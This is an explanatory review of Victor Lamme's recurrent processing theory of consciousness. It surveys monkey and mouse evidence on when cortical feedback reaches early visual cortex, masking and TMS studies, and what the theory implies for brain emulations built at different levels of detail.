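# Recurrent processing theory and feedback timing in cortical brain emulations

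## What are recurrent processing theory and brain emulation?

Recurrent processing theory, developed mainly by the University of Amsterdam neuroscientist Victor Lamme, is an account of how the brain produces conscious experience. When a person looks at something, signals first travel up through the visual areas of the brain, from simple analysis to complex. Soon afterwards, the higher areas send signals back down, and the visual areas exchange signals in loops. Lamme holds that these local loops are enough for the person to experience the thing, whether or not she attends to it, remembers it or can say that she saw it.

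A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. Every emulation copies some features of the brain's feedback and simplifies or omits others. If Lamme is right, some of these simplifications are harmless, but others would produce a model that behaves like cortex but experiences nothing.

### Experience and access

"Consciousness" has more than one sense, and the theory concerns one of them. Suppose a woman is reading in her kitchen when the refrigerator stops humming. She notices the silence, and it seems to her that she had been hearing the hum all along. If she had, she had phenomenal consciousness of it, meaning there was something it was like for her to hear it. But she lacked access consciousness of it, because the information was not available for her to report, reason about or act on until the noise stopped.

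She might be wrong. Her brain may have registered the hum without any experience, and she may have formed the impression of having heard it only when it ended. Asking her more questions won't help much, since every answer draws on access. Lamme likewise argues in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that people cannot check whether they are having an experience without using attention, memory or inner speech. Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the difficulty. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review, notes that some authors use "awareness", "consciousness" and "subjective experience" interchangeably, while others keep them apart.

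### The visual cortex and its connections

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through contacts called synapses. If its voltage rises far enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical impulse that travels down a fibre called the axon to synapses on other cells. The cortex is the folded sheet of neurons at the surface of the brain, and anatomists divide it into areas. Lamme puts the number of visual areas at 30 to 40 in his contribution to Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025). *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, as that paper is titled, grew out of a 2022 debate between defenders of competing theories.

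V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Each V1 neuron responds to features in a small patch of the image, such as an edge at a particular angle. Higher areas respond to larger and more complex things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* mentions areas that specialise in faces, places and word forms.

Feedforward connections carry signals from lower areas to higher ones, such as from V1 towards the face areas. Feedback connections carry signals from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections link distant neurons within the same area. When an image appears, the first wave of activity up the hierarchy is called the feedforward sweep. It takes only about 10 milliseconds at each level, according to Lamme (2006). Recurrent processing is the exchange of signals through feedback and horizontal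 connections that follows this sweep.

Lamme has spent much of his career on one picture that shows what the loops might be for, a square filled with short lines that slant one way on a background of lines that slant the other way. Each V1 neuron responds directly to only a small patch of the image, which doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the line there belongs to the square or the background. That depends on the surrounding lines, many of them far outside the patch. Yet V1 neurons in awake monkeys fire more, after a delay, when their patch lies on the square. Neuroscientists call this extra late firing figure-ground modulation, and Lamme attributes it to feedback from areas that take in more of the image.

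### Four stages of visual processing

Lamme classifies the processing that follows a stimulus in two ways. The first is by depth, meaning whether signals stay within the visual areas or go on to the frontal areas that deal with attention, report and action. The second is by whether the processing is purely feedforward or has become recurrent. Together, these distinctions give four stages, which Mudrik and colleagues set out as a grid.

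| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow (visual areas) | Stage 1: unconscious | Stage 3: phenomenal consciousness, or "seeing" |
| Deep (frontal areas too) | Stage 2: unconscious | Stage 4: access consciousness, or "knowing" |

In an example of stage 1, a face appears for an instant before a second image, called a mask, immediately replaces it. The viewer doesn't see the face, but the face area of the visual cortex responds to it. At stage 2, the brain processes an unseen stimulus further. Lamme cites an experiment by van Gaal and colleagues in which invisible stimuli activated frontal regions and triggered inhibitory control, the process by which a person holds back an action.

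A single experiment illustrates stages 3 and 4. It is a version of one by Scholte and colleagues, and Lamme's 2006 paper describes it. Participants watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels. Now and then textured squares appeared in the surroundings. Half of the participants said afterwards that they had not seen any squares, but recordings showed recurrent processing among their visual areas all the same. That is stage 3. When participants did report the squares, the interactions had spread more widely, possibly into frontal and parietal cortex, which is stage 4. (The numbers are labels more than a timetable: in Lamme's account stages 2 and 3 begin at around the same time.)

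Lamme differs from other theorists in holding that the people who missed the squares still had a visual experience of them, but failed to attend to it or remember it and so had nothing to report. He thinks local recurrence was already sufficient for the experience, and the spread to frontal areas would have added only the ability to use it and talk about it.

The global neuronal workspace theory, which neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends, puts the boundary at stage 4, when a widespread network in frontal and parietal cortex suddenly ignites and broadcasts the information to the rest of the brain. Dehaene and his colleagues class stage 3 as "preconscious", meaning that the information could become conscious but has not yet done so.

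### How the theory developed

The theory began as work in physiology. Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) analysed how quickly neurons in different visual areas respond to an image in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*. They concluded that the feedforward sweep alone does not determine what a cortical neuron does, because feedback and horizontal connections later change what it responds to.

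By 2006 Lamme was making the much bolder proposal that scientists could define consciousness as recurrent processing. Lamme starts from split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the fibres between the two hemispheres. Such a patient denies seeing an object on the left, because the right hemisphere processes it and cannot speak, but can still draw the object with the left hand. Whether we conclude that the patient saw the object depends on whether we trust the speech or the drawing, and the behavioural experiments give no reason to prefer either.

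Lamme begins with cases that nobody disputes: a person who reports a clearly visible stimulus has experienced it, and a person who looks at a deeply masked one has not. He then looks for what differs in the brain between these cases. Masked stimuli can activate frontal neurons too, so activity in those neurons cannot be the crucial ingredient, and recurrence is the best remaining candidate. He adds that recurrent processing makes connected neurons active at the same time, which is the condition under which synapses change. Stimuli that are processed recurrently may therefore leave a lasting trace in the brain, while those that receive only feedforward processing may leave none.

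Masking shows that a burst of feedforward activity in frontal cortex is not enough for experience, but not that experience can occur without recurrent activity that reaches frontal cortex. In the undisputed cases of seeing, local and long-range loops occur together. Lamme was defending a method that counts neural evidence alongside what people say and do, and he did not claim that his definition was ultimately correct.

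Lamme laid out the four stages in a 2010 article, *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness*. By 2018 he was worried that, if loops are enough for experience, very simple animals would seem to have it, and quite simple machines might too. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme (2018) finds the same difficulty in many theories, which tend towards panpsychism, the view that all beings or even lifeless objects are conscious. He asks whether such theories need a further ingredient that would set a lower bound on which beings or devices have experiences.

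Lamme's later work puts more weight on what the loops do. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme (2020) asks which functions of vision occur only when people see consciously. The brain extracts features and recognises categories even under anaesthesia or masking. Lamme finds that masking abolishes perceptual organisation, which groups scattered features into objects and separates figures from their background, while inattention leaves it in place. He concludes that perceptual organisation marks the passage from unconscious to conscious seeing. A neuron that responds to faces signals only the category, whereas a person who sees a face sees its colour, shape, depth and motion as belonging to one thing.

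Part of the evidence comes from Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs are arranged so that viewers see a shape, such as a triangle, that isn't drawn. In 2017, Fahrenfort and colleagues showed these figures under two conditions that make people miss them. Masking disrupted the neural signal of the illusory shape but left the signal of the discs' contrast. In the attentional blink, where participants missed the figure because they were still busy with an earlier target, the signal of the illusory shape survived. So people can miss a stimulus in at least two ways, and only one interferes with vision. These results don't settle whether the second kind of miss leaves experience intact. In a 2020 paper, Lamme treats it as a failure of access, as a working assumption. He also concedes that the distinction between failures of vision and failures of access is blurred, since some filling-in of this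 sort seems to begin without consciousness. Patients with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of the visual field, report Kanizsa illusions even when one of the discs falls in the blind part.

The four stages in the 2020 paper are degrees of visibility: fully invisible, invisible by the viewer's own report, unattended, and seen with attention. The last two correspond to stages 3 and 4 in the grid above, but the first two do not correspond to shallow and deep feedforward processing.

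In his most recent statement of the theory, in Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme lists functionalism as its metaphysical commitment and says that the relevant functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". This wording suggests that something other than a brain's recurrent interactions might perform the same functions, which leaves the theory open to rival readings.

### Brain emulation and its levels of detail

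The usual definition of emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics that lead to them. In a footnote they make this more exact. Let a brain's state x change by a rule f that depends on its input I, and let a rule g turn the state into output O:

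x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. A model that gets the right outputs only through a clever choice of G does not emulate the brain. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

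Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or find that it had none.

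All of this depends on the level of description, and Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven. The two coarsest represent whole brain regions or abstract information processing, and the finest is quantum mechanics. The levels in between are the ones that matter for cortical feedback.

| Level of detail | What the model computes | What it can represent of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Population rates (level 3) | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | The average strength of the signal from a higher area to a lower one |
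| Point neurons (level 4) | The spikes of each neuron, with the neuron's shape left out | The moments at which feedback spikes arrive |
| Neurons with dendrites (level 5) | Voltages, currents and ion channels in separate compartments of each cell | Where on the cell's receiving branches, the dendrites, feedback arrives, and how the membrane there responds |
| Molecules (levels 6 to 10) | Concentrations of transmitters and proteins, down to single molecules | The chemical changes that feedback sets off at synapses |

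A firing-rate model computes the firing rates of populations of neurons, while a spiking model computes individual spikes, whether or not its neurons have dendrites.

A modeller can stop at one of these levels only if the finer ones make no difference to what happens above them, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Digital computers meet this condition, so software can emulate an old computer by copying its operations on bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies alter large ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has a level at which a modeller could stop, or which level that would be. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the invited experts thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9.

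The poll is weak evidence, and it does not directly concern experience. The workshop set philosophical questions aside, and participants estimated what it would take to reproduce how a brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria of success include "mind emulation", meaning an emulation with the same kind of experiences as the original, but they do not examine this criterion.

Models can also be detailed in some respects and not in others. Zanichelli and colleagues grade them separately on several dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the capacity of synapses to change, the realism of single neurons and the resolution in time. A model can have an excellent wiring diagram and very crude neurons. They consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and they too leave consciousness out. They report that, as of September 2025,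 researchers had models that span the whole fruit fly brain, but comprehensive emulation of mouse and human brains was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The first serious emulations of mammalian cortex may therefore copy only a region or a small volume, without the rest of the animal.

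The choice of level also matters morally. If experience is what gives a being moral claims on others, then whether anyone can wrong an emulation depends on whether it has the detail that experience requires. Two models of the same stretch of sensory cortex could produce the same outputs even if one is built from population rates and the other from spiking neurons with dendrites. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that mind emulation presupposes multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Accepting this still leaves open which features of the original must carry over. If average rates are enough, both models have experiences and researchers owe both some care. If the timing of spikes or the chemistry of synapses is essential, the simpler model may feel nothing, in which case restrictions on its use would hold back research without benefiting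 anyone. Lamme's view of stage 3 makes the judgement harder, because an emulated sensory cortex might have experiences but no means of reporting them, so a lack of reports would not be evidence that it felt nothing.

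## When does feedback reach early visual cortex, and what does it change?

If Lamme is right, a person's visual cortex responds to a picture for a short period before she experiences it. Experimenters can look for the end of this period by recording from V1, because neurons there respond first to signals from the eyes and then to signals from the rest of the visual cortex. Most of the recordings come from monkeys and mice.

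### The first wave

A monkey's V1 neurons start to respond about 40 milliseconds after a picture appears. *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities of the early visual system* puts the response in higher visual areas at about 90 ms. Frontal cortex responds at roughly 100 to 120 ms. People are somewhat slower. Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking and transcranial magnetic stimulation*, put the first response in human V1 at 55 to 70 ms. The times also depend on the picture, partly because the magnocellular pathway from the eye runs 10 to 15 ms ahead of the parvocellular pathway.

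Lamme and Roelfsema based their distinction between feedforward and recurrent processing on a comparison of 48 studies of how soon neurons in various areas respond to a sudden stimulus. As Schmidt (2008) explains in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, they found that activity spreads to most of the cortex, including areas that control movement, within about 150 ms. That leaves each stage only about 10 ms to pass the signal on. This is about the usual gap between two spikes in an active neuron, so a neuron at one stage fires about once before the next stage starts to respond.

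Feedback comes too late to shape that first spike, because a signal would have to go up to the next area, make neurons there fire and come back, which on the same estimate takes at least 20 ms. Lamme and Roelfsema concluded that the front of the wave is essentially free of feedback from within the cortex.

Their argument doesn't apply to all activity behind the leading edge of the feedforward sweep, because neurons go on firing after their first spike and feedback can reach them quickly. Hupé and colleagues found that feedback affected a lower area as little as 10 ms after that area first responded. Tapia and Beck point out that exchanges within and between neighbouring areas of the human brain could begin before 100 ms, the time some researchers use to divide feedforward activity from feedback. V1 may therefore be exchanging signals with V2, the next area up, before the first spikes reach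 frontal cortex. The feedforward sweep ends at a different moment in each area, so a single cut-off time cannot separate it from recurrent processing across the whole cortex, in a brain or in an emulation.

### Figures and backgrounds

In 1995 Lamme published recordings from V1 in awake monkeys looking at the textured square. A V1 neuron's receptive field is the patch of the image that drives it directly. In the parts of monkey V1 that these experiments usually sample, the field is about one degree wide, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The square was about four times as wide. An experimenter can position the square so that the receptive field falls either in the middle of it or on the background, and can swap the two slants so that the lines inside the field are identical in both cases. Any difference in firing must then be due to the image outside the field.

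At first there was no difference, but 30 to 40 ms after the initial response, the neurons began to fire more if their patch belonged to the square, according to *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel*. Zipser and colleagues extended the work to more complex arrangements in 1996. The extra firing depended on how the scene looked as a whole, with larger responses wherever the patch appeared to be part of a figure.

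The neurons' responses change in several stages, which *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* places about 40 ms apart. The neurons first signal the slant of the lines. They then respond more strongly at the edges of the square, and finally across its whole surface, which neuroscientists call filling-in. Together with the latencies above, these intervals give the following approximate timetable for a monkey.

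| Time after the picture appears | Response |
|---|---|
| 40 ms | V1 neurons signal the slant of the lines in their patch |
| 80 ms | V1 neurons fire more if their patch lies on the edge of the square |
| 90 ms | Higher visual areas respond |
| 100 to 120 ms | Frontal cortex responds |
| 120 ms | V1 neurons fire more anywhere inside the square |

The times come from different experiments, so differences of 10 ms between them are unreliable. Still, filling-in begins at about the time the first wave reaches frontal cortex, which leaves little time for a signal to return from there. This fits Lamme's view that the relevant loops are local to the visual areas.

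When Lamme and colleagues damaged V3 and higher visual areas in monkeys, V1 neurons still responded selectively to the slant of the lines and fired more at the edges of the figure, but the extra firing inside the figure disappeared. Filling-in therefore depends on areas above V2. The edge response could come from either V2 or horizontal connections within V1, since the lesions spared both. Zhaoping (2025) describes a popular opinion that feedback produces much of the influence from outside the receptive field. Many researchers hold it because they believe axons within the cortex are too slow to carry that influence. For edges at least, that belief is weaker evidence than a lesion result. An emulation of V1 with all its horizontal connections but no higher areas might detect the outline of the square but not fill it in.

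Mice show a similar pattern, which matters because researchers can control neurons more precisely in mice than in monkeys. In *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse*, Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues (2018) first tested whether mice could do the task. The mice chose between two touch screens, one of which showed a circle of stripes on a background of perpendicular stripes, and earned milkshake for touching the circle. They learned to do this and could still find the circle when its size or position changed.

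The same group then recorded from V1 in four other mice that were awake but had no task. Neurons fired more for figures than for background, and most at the edge. Some figure-related activity appeared even when the experimenters put a grey disc on the stripes so that the neuron's own patch contained only plain grey. The mice had nothing to report and no reward to win, so at least some of the modulation does not depend on preparing a response.

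### Late activity and seeing

Late V1 activity would support Lamme's theory only if it occurred when animals see and not when they don't. Lamme and colleagues tested this by comparing awake and anaesthetised monkeys. *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998) reports that the extra firing for figures disappeared under anaesthesia. Feature extraction survives anaesthesia, so the cortex had not shut down.

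Schnabel and colleagues, however, mention an earlier experiment in which figures evoked more activity than background in V1 of anaesthetised mice, though with a different distribution across the cortical layers. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches by V4 neurons* reports weak figure-ground signals, starting at 79 ms, in V4, an area several steps above V1. Those monkeys had received fentanyl, which relieves pain without removing consciousness, while Lamme's had received isoflurane, which removes it. The contrast might therefore reflect the drugs' different effects on consciousness, or only the difference between V4 and V1.

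If one eye receives a stream of flashing patterns, a person may fail to see a picture shown to the other eye, an effect called continuous flash suppression. Researchers originally linked related changes in the firing of early visual areas directly to conscious perception. But *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports that conflict between the eyes still strongly suppressed the responses of 127 recorded neurons in five anaesthetised mice. A signal that tracks what awake subjects see can therefore persist when the animal is unconscious, although this suppression is a different effect from figure-ground modulation.

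Masking avoids one difficulty with drugs because the animal stays awake. In 2002 Lamme and colleagues used a mask to stop monkeys from detecting the textured figure. The mask did not change V1 activity in the first 100 ms, which reflected the slant of the lines, but it disrupted the later activity that distinguishes figure from background. Tapia and Beck conclude that masks interfere with feedback more than with the first wave, at least when the target and mask do not blur together before they reach the cortex.

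Disrupted feedback might not be the main reason that masks impair performance. In *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex*, Gale, Strawder and colleagues (2024) had mice and people locate a brief stimulus that was followed by a mask. People's ratings of how well they saw the stimulus fell along with their accuracy. In mice, masking and artificially silencing V1 impaired performance over a similar period, but they had different effects on how often the animals responded and how often they were right. V1 activity matched the mice's behaviour only when the researchers counted it over a long window. Perhaps the brain adds up evidence over time and the mask contaminates the total.

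The best comparison keeps the picture the same and sorts trials by what the monkey does, as Supèr and colleagues did in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001). The monkeys sometimes missed even conspicuous stimuli, and on those trials the V1 activity that normally comes after 100 ms was weaker. The early response did not differ, so the misses were not just failures of the signal to get from the eye to the cortex.

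But the experimenters counted a stimulus as seen when the monkey detected it, which tests access. On Lamme's view, a monkey that misses a stimulus could be in the same state as the people in Scholte's experiment who noticed no squares. On his view, V1 activity could rule this out, but using it that way would assume the theory instead of testing it.

A lapse of attention could also weaken late activity. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds in the visual cortex and influence contrast perception* reports recordings from V1 and V4 during tasks that drew attention away from the textures. Neurons still responded differently to figure and background, most clearly when the figure was convex and closed. This result favours Lamme's separation of perceptual organisation from attention but doesn't establish it, because some earlier experiments found no such modulation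 without attention, and the figures in this study may have been conspicuous enough to attract attention by themselves.

### Silencing the visual cortex

Because recordings only show which activity occurs together, researchers use optogenetics to test what causes what. They make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then use a lamp or laser to switch activity on or off at a set time.

In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) let V1 respond to a picture and then silenced it after different delays. The mice licked a left or right spout to show where a figure was. Without the late part of the V1 response, they could still detect a simple shape on a plain background, but could no longer find a figure that differed from a textured background only in its pattern. The study also compared neural responses to figure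 and background. The image inside the neurons' receptive fields was identical in the two conditions, according to *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, a reanalysis of the recordings.

The team also found that silencing higher visual areas weakened figure-ground modulation in V1. Part of the mechanism is a release from inhibition. Figures increased the activity of one class of inhibitory neurons, VIP cells, and reduced that of another, somatostatin cells. The net effect was that pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons, fired more. Silencing the VIP cells reduced the modulation. A model with a single generic type of inhibitory neuron could not reproduce this mechanism, although it might produce the same extra firing another way.

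Kirchberger says in Medical Xpress' *Feedback activity in the visual cortex is necessary for the perception of objects* (2021) that feedback to V1 is necessary for separating figures from their background. The mouse experiments come close to showing this. Silencing higher areas shows that feedback contributes to the late V1 signal, and silencing V1 late shows that the mice need late V1 activity to find the figure. However, silencing V1 late also cuts off its output to the higher areas, so the mice might fail because those areas stop receiving input from V1. The cortex also may not detect figures alone, since *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice* implicates a midbrain structure too.

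In easier tasks, performance depends mostly on the first spikes. In *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination*, mice made a simple visual discrimination while the experimenters silenced V1 at different times. The mice were right 76% of the time when silencing began 80 ms after V1 started to respond, and 92% of the time when it began at 300 ms. The early response was enough for performance well above chance, though later activity evidently helped. In *Stimulating PV cells at nonsilencing levels*, Kukovska, Wilmes and colleagues (2025) disturbed V1 without silencing it, by mildly driving inhibitory neurons called PV cells. Early stimulation improved the discrimination of striped patterns, and late stimulation made it worse. This result doesn't mean that mice always need late activity to tell two patterns apart, because a distorted late signal may cause errors in later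 areas that a missing one would not.

How long an animal needs V1 can also depend on its task. In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex in perception*, Oude Lohuis, Pie and colleagues (2022) showed three groups of mice the same moving stripes and played them the same continuous tone. Occasionally the stripes changed direction or the tone changed frequency. Four mice had learned to lick when the stripes changed and ignore the tone. Another 17 had to report both changes, licking on one side for the stripes and on the other for the tone. Seven more received no rewards linked to the changes. The two trained groups detected visual changes about equally well, but the mice that had to report both changes took longer to respond.

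A change in the stripes produced a brief early response in V1 in all three groups. Only the trained mice showed a second wave, at about 200 ms, mainly when they detected the change. For changes near the limit of detection, neuronal activity began to differ between hits and misses at about 162 ms in the mice that monitored only vision and 288 ms in those that also monitored sound. Silencing V1 from 200 ms impaired detection only if this report-related activity had not yet begun. It therefore impaired detection in the mice that also monitored sound, whose task was more demanding, even though the visual input was the same.

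This result is hard to reconcile with the view that all late V1 activity is a sign of experience. Giving a mouse a sound to listen for as well should not change how much recurrent processing it needs to experience a set of stripes. The second wave also partly reflected licking and success at the task, and Oude Lohuis and colleagues cite evidence that such activity starts in prefrontal cortex and spreads back to sensory areas. The second wave looks more like Lamme's stage 4 than his stage 3. Figure-ground modulation is a better candidate for stage 3, since it begins earlier in monkeys and occurs in mice that have no task.

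Illusions are another way to separate what reaches the eye from what the brain adds. Saeedi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex under top-down modulation*, presented mice with groups of white circles on a black screen, with short segments coloured grey. To people, the grey seems to spread into the gaps and form dark stripes that drift across the screen. Of 520 V1 neurons, 57% responded to both these illusory stripes and real ones. Most of these neurons preferred the same direction of movement in both cases.

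The researchers also tried to rule out simpler explanations. Adding white rings, which stop the grey from seeming to spread, abolished the response, although the grey segments still moved in the same way. In a separate experiment, 104 of 234 neurons responded to the illusion even though the circles barely touched their receptive fields. Neurons responded later to illusory stripes than to real ones, and inhibiting higher visual areas reduced the response to illusory stripes but not to real ones.

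The illusion result is good evidence that feedback helps produce a signal for something that is not physically in the image. It is less clear whether the mice saw the stripes. Their pupils reacted to the illusion much as human pupils react to apparent changes in brightness, which suggests that it affected them in a similar way. Pupils respond to light without any decision by the animal, so the mice didn't have to be trained to report what they saw, but a pupil response can't establish that they experienced anything.

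### Isolating the feedback itself

Silencing a whole area doesn't isolate the effect of its feedback, because the area also sends signals upwards and sideways that the animal may need for its task. *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* reports that mice became worse at a visual discrimination when experimenters silenced either V1 or LM, a higher visual area, within 100 ms of the stimulus. The effect of silencing LM may not be due to the loss of feedback to V1. *Performance in even a simple perceptual task depends on mouse secondary visual areas* reports that the animals performed poorly mainly because the higher areas themselves lost activity, and not only because V1 lost their feedback. This is less of a problem for the finding that V1 responses to figures and illusions weaken, because those responses were measured in V1 rather than inferred from behaviour. Even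 so, the lost signals could normally reach V1 by an indirect route.

A cleaner method is to silence only the ends of the feedback axons. In *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, researchers used viruses to label the connections from V4 to V1 in monkeys, then inactivated those connections where they end in V1. This left V1's local connections and feedforward input intact. Individual V1 neurons responded less strongly, and the population represented the stimulus less accurately. The change then spread back up to V4, as one would expect in a loop.

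The monkeys in that experiment were paying attention to particular places, not looking for figures in a texture. Using the same method in a figure-ground task would show whether filling-in and figure detection both fail when V1 loses only its feedback from higher areas. It would still test access, because an animal can show that it has found a figure only by doing something, such as moving its eyes or licking a spout.

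## Does local feedback produce experience or only prepare it for report?

Recurrent processing theory makes two claims about vision. The necessity claim is that a person has no visual experience without recurrent processing, however much her brain processes the image. The sufficiency claim is that she has a visual experience once her visual areas exchange signals in the right way, even if those signals don't reach the rest of her brain. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* states the two claims separately, and either could be true without the other. If the necessity claim is true, an emulation with no feedback would have no visual experience. Concluding that an emulated visual cortex with no frontal areas would have visual experience requires the sufficiency claim.

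Many of Lamme's opponents accept that recurrent processing is necessary for experience. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* points out that purely feedforward processing is unconscious according to both the global workspace theory and integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Evidence that recurrent processing is necessary therefore supports a family of theories. Lamme's dispute with the workspace theory is mostly about whether recurrent processing is sufficient, as is his dispute with higher-order theories, on which a person experiences something only if her brain also represents or monitors its own perceptual state.

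### Masks and missed targets

Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme found in *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007) that masks disrupt late visual activity in people, as they do in monkeys. They recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG) while participants tried to detect a textured figure.

In Tapia and Beck's summary, the figure affected the recordings in three stages when participants saw it. Activity in the first 110 ms reflected the feedforward sweep. After 110 ms, activity at the back of the head suggested that feedback had reached early visual areas, and a further wave of recurrent activity followed at 200 to 300 ms. With a mask, only the first stage remained, and participants did no better than chance.

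The masking result is what we would expect if local feedback is necessary for experience. But some researchers explain masking by inhibition between neighbouring neurons, without feedback. A mask strong enough to hide a figure also prevents the later, more widespread activity that workspace theorists consider decisive, so the result can't show whether the figure goes unseen because local feedback is lost or because that later activity is.

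The attentional blink helps to separate them, because people can miss a target even when nothing masks it. *Perceptual integration without conscious access* (Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment with Kanizsa figures that Lamme later used in his argument about perceptual organisation. Eleven people watched a stream of red distractors containing two black targets, and said whether each target formed an illusory surface. The second target came either 300 ms after the first, when people often miss it, or at least 600 ms after. On half of the trials, a strong mask followed the second target.

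The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the EEG whether a target was a Kanizsa figure or a control. It was most accurate about 264 ms after the target appeared, using mainly signals from the back of the head. This was the signal that the mask eliminated and the blink left intact. The signal of contrast, which survived the mask, came at about 90 ms. A later signal, at about 406 ms, varied with people's answers in every condition. It resembled the P300, a brain wave that researchers often associate with conscious access.

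But the mask affected people's answers much more than the blink did, and it might have disrupted local processing more simply because it was stronger. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, removed this difference by adjusting the mask until 30 participants did equally well, on average, with the mask and during the blink. In both conditions, participants' confidence was also an equally good guide to whether their answers were right.

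The mask still weakened the signal at 200 to 250 ms more than the attentional blink did, though in this larger sample the blink weakened it too. Noorman and colleagues then separated the response to the illusion from the response to the alignment of the lines around it. The mask eliminated the part of the signal specific to the illusion, but the blink did not. Both reduced the later signal, at 375 to 475 ms, by about the same amount.

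Participants in the two conditions therefore gave equally accurate answers, with equally well-judged confidence, even though the amount of local processing in their visual areas differed. If local recurrence is sufficient for experience, they experienced more of the illusion during the blink, but their answers and confidence didn't reflect the difference. A workspace theorist can explain the results more simply by saying that the experiences matched, as the answers did, and that the extra local processing was preconscious. Noorman and colleagues don't claim to settle which interpretation is right. They suggest looking for the same EEG signals in experiments that require no report.

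The result also complicates the claim that local feedback is necessary for experience. Masked participants could still tell, better than chance, whether the illusory triangle was there, even though the illusion-specific signal had disappeared. They may have judged from the alignment of the lines, or the EEG may have missed some weak recurrence.

### Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) briefly disturbs the cortex beneath a coil held against the head. *A new low*, a defence of the theory by the philosopher Kozuch, treats a TMS experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) as the theory's flagship study. A pulse over V5, a motion area, usually makes people see a moving flash of light (a phosphene). When a second pulse suppressed V1 about 25 ms later, they saw nothing. No image had come in through the eyes, and the activity began in V5, which is above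 V1 in the visual hierarchy. This is good evidence that seeing the flash depended on V5's signals getting back to V1, although suppressing V1 also deprives V5 of its main source of input.

Pulses over the back of the head can also stop people from seeing real images, most reliably when they come about 100 ms after the image appears. Supporters of the theory consider this too late to affect the feedforward sweep. But that is only about 40 ms after the signal reaches V1, and V1 may still be passing it on. *Feedforward and quick recurrent processes in early visual cortex* (2012) concludes that earlier pulses around this time may disrupt feedforward processing, and that only later ones may disrupt recurrent processing.

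*Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (Allen, Viola and colleagues, 2020) is another TMS study that has been used as evidence against the theory. In it, 50 people looked for a faint arrow in flickering noise. After each trial they said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything at all, and which way the arrow pointed, guessing if they had to. Every trial included a pulse at 110 ms, and most added either an early pulse, at 30 or 70 ms, or a late one, at 150 or 190 ms. Blocks with the coil turned away from the head served as a control.

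As Allen and colleagues expected, early pulses did more harm than late ones to guesses about arrows that people said they hadn't seen, though the overall evidence for this was weak. Unexpectedly, early pulses also did more harm to conscious detection, and the evidence for this was strong. An unplanned analysis suggested that late pulses instead made people more willing to report an arrow, whether or not one was there. The researchers propose that early activity serves perception and later recurrent activity serves the decision to report.

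These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they appear. Recurrent processing depends on the feedforward sweep, so disrupting the sweep should also disrupt the recurrence that follows. The pulse at 110 ms disturbed recurrence in every active condition, so the experiment never compared disrupted feedback with intact feedback. A pulse at 30 ms comes before signals from the image normally reach V1, so it can have an effect only by leaving the cortex in a disturbed state, which might last into the recurrent phase.

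Allen and colleagues recognise that the sweep might only prepare the way for consciousness, but they doubt that anyone can distinguish activity that enables experience from activity that constitutes it. Their doubt is reasonable, because if the theory can accommodate greater harm from early pulses as easily as greater harm from late ones, comparisons of this kind can't support it either.

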